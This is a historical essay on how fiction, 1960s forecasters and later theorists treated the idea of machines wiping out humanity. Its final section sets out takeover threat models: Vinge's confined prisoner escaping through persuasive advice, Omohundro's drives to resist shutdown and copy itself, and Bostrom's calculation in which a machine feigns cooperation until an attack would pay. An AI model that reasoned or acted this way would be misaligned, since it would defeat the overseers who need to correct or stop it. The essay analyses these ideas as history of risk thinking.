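In his 1965 paper, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He then called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. "This point" may refer to the condition about control or to the claim about the last invention. Good also recalled a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one, and treated it as a real objection to the intelligence explosion.

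Fiction had linked machines that redesign themselves to human extinction long before Good did. In S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929), machines learn to reproduce and then to design their own offspring, and the human race dies out. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of early popular ideas about robots, Wright presents this as the next stage of evolution, which only a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented. Von Neumann and Good later gave reasons for thinking that somebody could build such a machine.

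### Computer stories before 1963

Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, surveyed computer stories for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* and found that revolt by machines against their makers "no longer seems to be a major theme". Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, suggested two reasons. The first was that she had left out robots, and a computer usually can't move around. The second was that Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, had accustomed writers to obedient machines.

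More of the stories were about people who let computers do their thinking. In Asimov's "The Feeling of Power", people have relied on computers for so long that a man who can multiply with pencil and paper astonishes everyone. Others resemble Wiener's warning about machines that follow instructions too literally. In "Dumb Waiter", the computers that run an evacuated city obstruct residents who try to come home three years later.

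Ascher discusses three stories under the heading of extinction, but in none of them do computers set out to kill anyone. In one, the United Nations asks a computer to describe the world in 2200. It answers, "One world under God", and further questions reveal that this is because *Homo sapiens* is extinct. In Clarke's "The Nine Billion Names of God" (1953), Tibetan monks use a computer to finish listing God's names, and the stars go out.

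The third story, "The Maker of Computing Machines", is closer to the subject. An inventor builds machines that pursue goals, judge their own success and change their goals, and realises too late that he should have given them the goal of benevolence. The machines invent terrible weapons. The inventor's son wants to destroy the machines, but his father replies that they will destroy themselves. Ascher calls the story allegorical, and the self-destructive machines evidently represent people. Even so, its moral about goals is almost the same as the advice Good gave at IBM in 1958.

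Ascher suspected that the fear of machine rule was stronger among the public than among science fiction writers. She quoted a local newspaper that reassured its readers that "one can always pull out the plug". Her survey came out just before a run of much more violent stories, the first in a magazine dated January 1963.

### Who dies and who rules

The best-known works of the 1960s differ widely in what happens to people, both from one another and from "With Folded Hands", the 1947 story that influenced many later ones.

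| Work | Who dies | Who rules at the end | Why the machines act | Do they improve themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Hardly anyone | The machines | They have orders to serve people and keep them from harm | No, an inventor designed them |
| Fred Saberhagen, Berserker stories (from 1963) | Everything living on many planets | Nobody, as the war goes on | Their extinct builders ordered them to destroy life | They repair and build one another |
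| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | People the computers attack or execute | Two defence computers that have joined together | They have orders to prevent war | Yes |
| Hannes Alfvén, *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966) | Most of humanity | Computers | They take over the running of society as it grows too complex for people | Yes |
| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | All but five people, and later four of those | A computer | It hates its makers | It wakes up and links itself to its rivals |
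| Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Four astronauts | People | Viewers disagree | No |

Only Ellison's story leaves humanity effectively extinct. Three military computers, built to fight a third world war, become conscious and merge. The resulting machine, AM, kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Only one person is left at the end, as in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, and AM has turned him into a shapeless creature that cannot harm itself.

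People would probably still die in Ellison's story if the machine, AM, could not improve itself. Its makers kept adding parts to it for the war until it became conscious, and they had already given it the means to kill. The plot requires a machine that hates people and has weapons, but that machine doesn't have to design a better one.

Saberhagen's Berserkers also kill without hatred. They are giant armed spacecraft that an alien race built to win a war, with orders to destroy all life. That race and its enemy are long dead, but the machines are still following their orders when they reach human space. The builders presumably wanted only their enemies dead, so the Berserkers are an extreme case of the badly chosen goal Wiener described. They can build more of their own kind, which makes them hard to defeat, but they would kill everything they met even without this ability.

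The first Berserker story includes a system that learns, but it is on the human side. A Berserker has a weapon that stops people thinking, and it tests the weapon by making a pilot play simplified checkers. The pilot gets his pet animal to play for him. He gives it a small box for each position on the board, containing coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. He removes the beads that lead to defeat, so the animal's play improves even though it doesn't understand the game. Like Samuel's program, the system of boxes gets better at one game and can't do anything else.

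Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* under the name Olof Johannesson. The book is a history of the world, written in a distant future when computers are the highest form of life and people matter mainly because they built the first ones. Computers gradually take over government, medicine and industry. Then the network breaks down, and most people die because they no longer know how to live without it. The survivors rebuild the network, and the computers then make sure that they no longer depend on people.

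The machines in Alfvén's book improve themselves, but the mass deaths happen because the machines stop, not because they improve. Darrach gave a similar warning in *Life* about switching off a computer that ran the economy. Alfvén also explained why people without a function might die out, which Good did not do in 1970. The book is a satire whose narrator admires everything that would horrify most readers, so it is uncertain how far Alfvén meant it as a forecast. An American paperback edition had the title *The End of Man?*

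In *Colossus*, self-improvement leads to machine rule. The United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. The computer discovers that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two computers begin exchanging mathematics that soon goes beyond anything people know. When the governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until it is restored. Colossus later orders people to build it a more powerful successor.

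*AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises the novel's plot as an arms race in which one computer "self-improves enough to take control of the planet". This omits that the governments handed over their missiles before either machine had improved itself. Greater intelligence helps Colossus see through its makers' attempts to disarm it, but a much less intelligent machine with the same weapons could also have blackmailed the world. The people in the novel survive under a ruler that promises to end war, so the story depicts loss of control without extinction. In 1962 Good had imagined almost the same merger of computers and welcomed it.

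None of the six works has the plot of *Automata*, in which machines design better machines and people die out as a result. One likely reason is that a story needs characters. If a machine becomes far more intelligent than everyone within months and then kills them all, the characters have little to do and nobody survives to narrate. Ellison avoids the problem by sparing five victims, and Alfvén by telling the story from long afterwards. Essayists such as Clarke did not have this problem, because an essay can end with no humans left.

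### Orders that the machines obey

Williamson's story is the least violent of the six, except perhaps for *2001*, and deals the most with control. It appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*. Underhill, who is struggling to make a living selling androids, finds that a new company has opened in his town. One great brain on a distant planet controls the company's small black "humanoids", which have a single Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

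The humanoids take over with hardly any force. One comes to Underhill's office and asks him to sign over all his property in exchange for its services, because "human enterprise is no longer necessary". The company offers every household a free trial, and Underhill's salesman resigns because his humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. The bank stops lending to Underhill because it prefers his solvent new competitor. When he drives through a red light, the humanoid that stops him explains that driving is too dangerous for people. It says there will be no need for police once everyone is "completely supervised".

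Every step follows from the directive. People do come to harm when they drive, work or live without supervision, so a machine ordered to prevent harm has a reason to stop them. The directive also includes "obey", but it doesn't specify which part comes first when somebody wants to do something risky. Williamson published his account of this weakness eleven years before Good recommended giving machines "the aim of serving human beings", a remedy with the same weakness. The machine in Good's 1970 story, which gains power by giving good advice, is much closer to Williamson's humanoids than to AM.

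### Good and HAL

Good had a small part in the most famous of these works, *2001*, as an adviser to Stanley Kubrick. In the film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter and kills four of the five astronauts before the survivor disconnects it. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) places Good's advisory work in Hollywood in 1967, while a post by the university's archivists places it before he moved to the United States in July 1967. The earlier date is more likely because Kubrick made the film near London and Good lived in England before the move, though he may have advised Kubrick more than once.

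Kubrick had also planned to open the film with interviews of scientists. *2001 The Secrets of Kubrick's Classic* (Barnes, 2005) reports that Good was one of 21 people interviewed in 1966. He suggested that telepathy might be the next stage of human evolution and that computers might have personality traits. He stood by the second suggestion in 2005, when he complained that his Windows 98 computer told lies and said that people would call a human neurotic for behaving that way. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, also compares HAL to a neurotic, in a line that accompanies *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 2020). Good may have influenced the comparison, but it is an obvious one to make.

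Clarke's novel credits Good and Minsky with an imaginary discovery of the 1980s, a way of growing artificial brains automatically. The obituary *Professor Jack Good* says instead that the novel quoted the 1965 paper to explain how HAL acquired a mind of its own. The novel adds that the details of such a brain would be far too complicated for anyone to understand, which resembles Wiener's worry about machines whose designers can't follow their reasoning. But HAL doesn't threaten anyone outside the ship or design a successor, so the film, on which Good advised, contains no intelligence explosion.

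It isn't clear why HAL kills the crew. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* quotes Kubrick's 1969 explanation that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. The other common explanation, which early drafts of the script support, is that HAL's orders to hide the purpose of the mission from the crew conflicted with its basic programming. On this reading, killing the crew would resolve the conflict because HAL would no longer have to deceive them. HAL would then be much like the humanoids, a machine that does something terrible while trying to follow its instructions.

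The most relevant discussion of extinction connected with the film was in interviews that Kubrick cut before release. Scraps from the Loft reproduces the transcript of one, with the Columbia University physicist Gerald Feinberg, from Jerome Agel's book *The Making of Kubrick's 2001* (1970). Feinberg hoped that the superintelligent machine would not literally be mankind's last invention. He said some people had worried that such machines "might decide that human beings were unnecessary". He disagreed because he thought machines have no motives except those they get from outside, presumably from us. Even if they began to improve themselves, he said, the results would be as much our inventions as theirs.

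Feinberg's remark is good evidence that scientists were discussing the idea, since he mentions it as something other people believed and connects it with self-improvement. His answer to it is weaker, because the humanoids got their only motive from a human inventor and the Berserkers got theirs from their builders. Feinberg thought people might decide not to build superintelligent machines, though he couldn't think of a case in which mankind had been able to do something so important and had refused.

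### Did the stories make the danger easier to dismiss?

Some people think fiction writers kept the idea alive when few scientists would discuss it. Good's 1965 remark supports this, as does the fact that he treated a story as an objection to be answered. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge similarly suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps "felt the first concrete impact" of what Good described.

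Others think the stories gave scientists an easy way to dismiss the danger. Science fiction films did have a poor reputation. Kubrick's assistant Tony Frewin told Barnes that Kubrick planned the interviews because he feared audiences would take a serious film about extraterrestrial life for another "bug-eyed monster film". Fiction also gave people a misleading picture of the danger. Half a century later, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) described HAL as "malign", although neither of the usual explanations of its behaviour involves malice. The Singularity Institute, an American research group that studied the risks of advanced AI, felt it had to explain that it was not talking about a "robot rebellion", which it called the stuff of science fiction.

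The evidence that fiction helped is more direct than the evidence that it hurt, because Good said where he had met the idea. It is hard to show that stories about the danger kept any particular scientist from taking it seriously. Wiener dismissed talk of robots taking over the earth as science fiction, but he still thought that machines could doom mankind. He was rejecting the robot revolt, which is the plot Čapek and Ellison used. He feared a machine that carries out a badly chosen order, which was already the plot of "With Folded Hands".

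## Did professional forecasters count it among the dangers, and if not, why?

By the mid-1960s, some people forecast the future for a living, working for governments and companies that had to plan weapons, schools and factories years ahead. They tried to be more systematic than novelists or essayists. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a later paper, traces much of the field's early impetus to studies at the engineering company TRW and at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the American military. These forecasters listed dangers so that somebody could act on them, so extinction by machines should appear on their lists if they took it seriously.

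### The RAND survey

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer asked six panels of experts about the next 10 to 50 years. The panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Gordon and Helmer invited about 150 people, and 82 replied, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov took part.

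The experts never met as a group. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and between rounds the organisers told everyone how the group had answered and why some members disagreed. People could then change their minds without backing down in public. RAND called this the Delphi technique. It brought opinions closer together, with the final spread of answers typically five eighths of the original.

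For most developments, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the event had an even chance of happening. They published the median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers. These are some of the results for computers:

| Development | Median year | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management, for industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
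| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| The same link (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum living | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

The typical automation expert expected a machine to outscore nearly everyone on one kind of test, an intelligence test, within about 26 years. This forecast wasn't eccentric, since Marvin Minsky had predicted, according to Burck, that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

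The IQ question began as a broader one about when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. The organisers put this to the automation panel in an early round. Opinions differed widely, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording was ambiguous, so in the next round they asked about IQ tests instead, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the span of the middle half of the answers shrank from 40 years to 16.

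The organisers offered the reworded question as an example of how clearer wording can produce agreement. But the rewording replaced a question about which kind of mind would lead on Earth with one about a test score. The old question was the closest the survey came to the claim that machines would replace humans, and the organisers dropped it because the experts could not agree on it. The science panel had also considered this possibility and thought it would not happen soon, if ever.

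Gordon and Helmer ended their account of the forecasts with four warnings. The first was about another major war, which the panel gave a 10 per cent chance within ten years and a 20 or 25 per cent chance within 25 years (the report gives both figures for the longer period). The second was that food and other resources might be plentiful but badly shared, and the fourth was that people might misuse genetic engineering and drugs that prolong life.

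The third warning was that an automated economy might need only the most able people, and that most of the population could become "economically useless". A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, but the majority thought measures such as retraining and new kinds of jobs would prevent the worst of it.

The report neither predicts nor warns of human extinction caused by machines. For 2100, a date for which it no longer claims any consensus, it describes a world of about 8 billion people with household robots. The war panel proposed 42 ways to make a major war less likely, from stronger conventional forces to a world court. None addresses the danger Norbert Wiener had described in 1960, a machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons and follows a badly written rule for victory.

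### Memoranda, books and magazines

In March 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of 26 writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution* (Agger, Armstrong and colleagues, 1964). The committee included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal. Its members argued from official statistics on jobs, productivity and poverty rather than from a survey.

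The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Since most people got their income from jobs, millions would be unable to buy what the machines made. Officially, 4 million people, or about 5.5 per cent of the workforce, were unemployed, but the committee thought over 8 million wanted work and didn't have it. It proposed that the government guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. In its covering letter, the committee warned that without such policies the country would fall into "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

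The memorandum by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution never suggests that machines could cause human extinction. It says that cybernation was already reorganising society "to meet its own needs", which sounds like a claim about loss of control, but the committee was describing an economic system that people had failed to manage. Its remedy was democratic planning, including government licences to regulate how fast cybernation spread. The memorandum says elsewhere that the new weapons "can obliterate civilization", but it treats weapons and computers as separate revolutions and never describes a computer controlling the weapons.

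Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, had also answered RAND's questionnaires. In his book *Inventing the Future* (1963), he named three great dangers to civilisation: nuclear war, overpopulation and an age of leisure, in which machines would leave people with nothing to do. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener looked further ahead than most in *The Year 2000* (1967), which speculated about the next 33 years. Kahn, an expert on nuclear strategy, was known for writing "scenarios", which Time's *The Futurists* describes as dramatised versions of alternative futures. Scenarios suit unlikely catastrophes much better than surveys do, because the writer doesn't need anyone else to agree that the events will happen.

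Two years later the biophysicist John Platt (1969), in *What We Must Do*, wrote about survival with far more urgency than the RAND work had. He called himself an optimist, but he thought people might never reach the better world ahead if they could not get through the next decade. He wanted scientists to mobilise as they had in the 1940s for wartime work on antisubmarine warfare and atomic energy. The article appeared in a leading scientific journal, which was thus willing to treat human survival as a research problem.

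Fortune's 1964 series on computers, written for business readers, comes closest to naming extinction. Burck opens his article by saying that people have always feared that their devices might overwhelm "and even destroy man himself", and that the computer makes this fear more real than any earlier invention did. But in the next paragraph he leaves extinction out when he sorts the fears about computers into three, which he says "encompass the lot". Computers may cause mass unemployment, reduce most people to a humiliatingly inferior role, or tempt people to hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

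Burck illustrates the fear of destruction with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction magazines, and he quotes no researcher who shared it. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2024), overstates this when he writes in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* that Burck found fears of the end of human civilisation among the scientists themselves.

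Some of the researchers Burck cites worried about handing decisions to machines. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had argued in Science that military computers might react so fast that the people nominally in charge would have no time to decide anything. Wiener had made a similar argument in 1960. Burck calls Johnson and Kobler's case one-sided because it assumes that people will do the worst possible thing. He adds that military experts were already studying the problem of speed, and that a company which left its judgement to machines would lose out to smarter competitors. Competition may well protect an economy by replacing foolish companies with better-run ones, but it doesn't protect against a nuclear war, after which there would be no second chance to manage things better.

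### Why they left it out

The absence of machine takeover from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study is weak evidence of what the forecasters believed. Clarke, one of the 82 respondents, had predicted in 1962 that machines would take over. Gordon and Helmer list his book in their bibliography, so they almost certainly knew of the idea. They also printed only a small selection of the comments they received, so a respondent may have raised it in one they left out. But the omission does show that they did not consider it one of the dangers planners most needed to hear about.

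#### Nuclear war and unemployment

The Cold War already threatened to end civilisation. War comes first among the RAND warnings, and it is the only threat in *The Triple Revolution* that could destroy everything. Anyone who believed there was a one-in-five chance of a major war within 25 years had good reason to deal with that before worrying about machines that did not exist.

This explains why machines weren't the first danger Gordon and Helmer named, but not why they left machines out of their warnings entirely. They did warn about eugenics, which they said was not yet a problem. They also weren't afraid of looking foolish, since they published forecasts about telepathy, mind reading, control of gravity, apes bred for low-grade labour, and comas long enough to serve as a kind of time travel.

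A better explanation is that the word "automation" made people think of jobs. The historian Hong describes the 1960s as a time of intense concern over automation. At a Caltech panel in February 1965, printed as *Computers and Humanity*, Louis Rader, a vice-president of General Electric, said unemployment was among the questions people most often raised about computers. RAND's organisers shared this concern. They asked their automation experts to predict when new technologies would arrive and to think about one social problem, unemployment. A panel that has to suggest remedies for unemployment will write about retraining and shorter working weeks.

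People could also measure unemployment. A forecaster could point to the jobless teenagers of 1964 but had no comparable evidence about a machine that redesigned itself.

Concern about jobs brought forecasters close to the idea of human extinction. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that people might become redundant, and Clarke asked in 1968 how many people an automated world would need. Gordon and Helmer had already imagined an economically useless majority and asked how such people could have an income, some status and a meaningful life. They took for granted that society would go on existing for the sake of its members. *The Triple Revolution* made the same assumption. It is reasonable as long as people are in charge, but if machines made the decisions, one would have to explain why they would keep supporting people they did not need.

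#### Reassurance from the industry

IBM's experts had dismissed the danger in 1960, and at least one other computer company also reassured the public. At Caltech, Rader began his answer about unemployment by praising the growth of his industry, which had put some 18,000 machines into use in the United States in about 15 years. Burck reports that many researchers shuddered at the field's name, "artificial intelligence", because its human overtones aroused emotional responses they considered irrelevant.

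All of this could have made the subject less respectable. But it is evidence of what the industry told the public, and there is no sign that any of these forecasters dropped a warning because of it. The RAND panels included people who knew computers at first hand, such as the mathematician Richard Hamming, and did not depend on newspapers for information. Industrialists did not always reassure the public, either. In an article that Caltech (1964) printed that December, Simon Ramo, president of the electronics company Bunker-Ramo, complained of an "enormous mismatch between technological acceleration and social lag".

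#### Critics of thinking machines

People who thought machines could never think had no reason to fear thinking machines. Good recalled in 1962 that most scientists had denied that intelligent machines were feasible when Turing wrote about them in 1950. Mortimer Taube, an American pioneer of information retrieval, still denied it in *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the field's quick early successes had given way to stagnation, and he compared its researchers to alchemists who mistook their first results for steps towards making gold. He thought that people solve problems partly by means that no list of rules can capture.

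The critics had good reason to doubt some predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Burck found in 1964 that Simon still held to this, although no program could yet play much better than an advanced novice. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Some people in the field were also cautious. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared themselves to pioneers on the edge of a continent who had so far "tested our axes on twigs".

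Doubts that intelligent machines were possible may have kept other forecasters away from the subject, but they don't explain the RAND survey, whose automation experts expected such a machine by about 1990. Dreyfus's paper, which RAND itself published, came too late to influence them.

Doubt about machine intelligence did not always reassure people. The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought that programs, unlike people, did not grow up, had no feelings, and pursued only one aim at a time. He told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He worried because machines didn't think that way. A machine with a single aim may be excellent at technical work but terrible at moral or military decisions, where nobody can state in advance everything that matters. This fear concerned machines that were less than human, so it did not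 depend on believing in Good's ultraintelligent machine.

#### How far ahead they looked, and how they asked

Most of these forecasts covered a few decades at most. *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), an influential essay on computers and jobs, considered "the next twenty years or so". Kahn and Anthony Wiener looked 33 years ahead, and Platt looked ten. Gordon and Helmer's survey of experts gave a sound reason to stop early. The middle half of the answers spanned, on average, about as many years as lay between the survey and the median date. If the median date for an event was 2000, that range typically ran from about 1988 to 2024.

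The survey's short horizon explains why forecasters left out the danger only if they expected a long delay between a very clever machine and a dominant one. The panellists expected a machine with an IQ above 150 around 1990, and their forecasts extended to the 2010s. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000, and that an intelligence explosion would follow quickly. Many of the panellists probably did expect a long delay, since they put the clever machine within a few decades but disagreed about whether computers would ever become the leading intelligence.

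The forecasters' method probably mattered more than any of this. According to Time, their basic tool was extrapolation from past and present trends. An intelligence explosion would break the trend, so a forecaster who extends the trend will miss it. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs for RAND could not hope to uncover spectacular surprises. Their Delphi method also favours the majority view, and they conceded that they had not done enough to draw out the reasons behind unusual opinions. Surveys of this type remained popular. In one, Firschein and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts when a list of imagined products would reach the market and how they would affect society.

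The automation panel's format could also hide a danger that its members thought serious but unlikely, a problem the RAND report doesn't discuss. The organisers reported the year in which an event became as likely as not. Suppose all 15 members had privately thought there was a 10 per cent chance that machines would wipe out humanity by 2014, and that the danger would then pass. The published date would have been "never", with perfect agreement among the experts, because the probability never reached 50 per cent. The war panel, by contrast, gave its answers as percentages, so Gordon and Helmer could make a 20 per cent chance of a major war within 25 years their first warning and call it intolerable.

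## What did later arguments add?

When I. J. Good told IBM in 1958 that self-improving machines might exterminate the human race, he didn't say why they would. Between 1988 and 2014 a few scientists and philosophers worked out a reason, and turned the forecast into an argument whose premises a reader can accept or reject one at a time. With the assumptions written out, it runs like this:

1. People will build a machine that improves itself until it far surpasses them.
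2. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
3. People will probably give it a goal that leaves out something they care about.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running, keep its goal and gather resources.
5. People need the same resources and might switch the machine off, so it has a reason to get rid of them.
6. People won't be able to confine it or stop it.
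7. Conclusion: no human beings will be left.

Good supplied the premise about self-improvement, and Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about badly specified goals. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended Wiener's point to machines that become far more powerful than their makers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known defence of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that most goals lead to the same subgoals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom concluded from this that a machine could kill everyone without malice. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could confine such a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion from an argument about competition.

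### Competition without hostility

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that machines would outcompete human genes in evolution. People pass on a fast-growing body of knowledge that their genes don't contain, and they keep more and more of it in machines. For now this culture still depends on human bodies. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, it will be able to evolve without people, and Moravec considers the takeover complete at that point. Samuel Butler had expected people to survive because machines needed them, but Moravec expected that need to end.

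In a later book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec explained how losing jobs could lead to people's deaths. Robot companies compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people can't afford any. To use invented numbers, if a hectare of farmland yields food worth $3,000 a year, and a robot company could earn $30,000 a year by covering it with solar panels, the company can outbid any farmer. If this happens everywhere, food becomes too expensive for people who can only sell things that machines supply more cheaply.

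This story already describes extinction without malice, because nobody in it wants people to starve. Its weak point is politics, since people own the land and write the laws at the start. Moravec granted this, and thought governments could tax the robots' output and keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. That works only as long as people still control the governments.

Moravec expected robots to be as intelligent as people by 2040. He welcomed them as successors to humanity in its present form because he hoped that human minds would move into machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, called Moravec's book dangerous.

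### Vinge's prisoner

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that "the physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. This wording is much plainer than Good's "redundant". But Vinge supports the possibility of extinction only with analogies, such as how people treat animals, and with a remark by the engineer Eric Drexler that governments with advanced technology might decide they no longer need citizens.

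His argument about control is more detailed. Drexler also expected superhuman machines, but thought people could use them safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thinks that within a few years of the prisoner's time, a minute or two for the masters, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The machine in Good's 1970 story also gains power by giving advice, but it has to outwit its operators, while Vinge's prisoner only has to think faster than the masters.

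Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. C. Maxwell Cade had expected rivalry between countries to have much the same effect.

The prison example is persuasive partly because human readers would want to get out. Vinge doesn't explain why a machine would want to. A machine that doesn't care where it is may stay in the house, however fast it thinks.

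### Goals that nobody meant

Arthur Samuel and the physicist Gerald Feinberg had both said that machines have only the motives they get from outside, and both found this reassuring. Yudkowsky started from nearly the same premise and found it alarming. A machine lacks not only hatred but also pity, and the common sense that tells a person what a request leaves out, unless its design produces them. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

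In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a proposal to make machines value human happiness by training them to recognise it in things like smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it does what its makers hoped. If it became powerful enough to rearrange matter, it could pursue the same goal and get far more smiles by filling space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

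This makes the problem worse than in Wiener's version, where the owner of the bottle factory could have found his mistake by looking in the warehouse. The makers of the smile machine could test it for years without finding theirs, because the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour until the machine is powerful.

Yudkowsky had outlined a remedy in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The machine should treat the goal its programmers wrote down as an approximation of what they meant, and their corrections as information about the real goal. If they told the smile machine it had misunderstood, it would revise its goal instead of resisting them. But the programmers would still have to get this part of the design right before the machine became too powerful to correct.

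Arthur C. Clarke saw no such problem in 1962, because he thought that more intelligent beings are more cooperative. Bostrom (2012) argues against assumptions of this kind in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from its instrumental goals, which are means to them. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill for any purpose, so Bostrom concludes that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

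One objection is that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom replies that some moral truths may motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a machine could be superb at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them. The AI researcher Mark Waser disagrees, arguing that intelligent agents tend towards ethical behaviour.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This claim is easier to defend because it concerns only what is possible, so it could be true even if nobody ever built, for example, a superintelligence that counts sand. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), similarly draws attention to the words "could be" in the supposition that a machine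 could be programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals.

### Why a harmless goal might not be harmless

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed February 2008), Omohundro uses a chess-playing robot to explain what was missing from Vinge's account. He argues that without special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. It wouldn't need to value these things for themselves, because staying on and gaining computing power would help it win more games. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

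Omohundro's other 2007 paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, connects this with John von Neumann's economics rather than his automata. Omohundro argues that machines which keep improving themselves will converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on rational choice. Such a machine gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average score.

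In the 1960s, self-improvement explained how a machine might become powerful, and Omohundro also uses it to help explain what the machine would do with that power. In Good's 1962 account, people teach the machine how it was built and then ask it to design a better one. Omohundro's machine improves itself without being asked, because a more capable machine is better at reaching almost any goal. Improvement also makes it pursue its goal more consistently.

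Bostrom lists five subgoals that would help with a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He is more cautious than Omohundro about some of them. For instance, a machine that can rely on expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. He compares such a machine to the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

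His main example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if it cooperates with its owners, it will calculate a trillion digits before they retire it. If it gets rid of people and takes over the Earth, it will calculate a million trillion. If it tries this and fails, its owners will destroy it before it has calculated any. If an attack has probability p of success, attacking gives an average of p × 1,000,000 trillion digits and cooperating gives 1 trillion, so the machine does better by attacking whenever p is greater than one in a million.

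People enter this calculation only as an obstacle. While the machine is too weak to have even that small chance, it cooperates, and its owners may conclude that it is safe. Bostrom writes that if the machine's situation changed so that destroying humanity would yield more decimals, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

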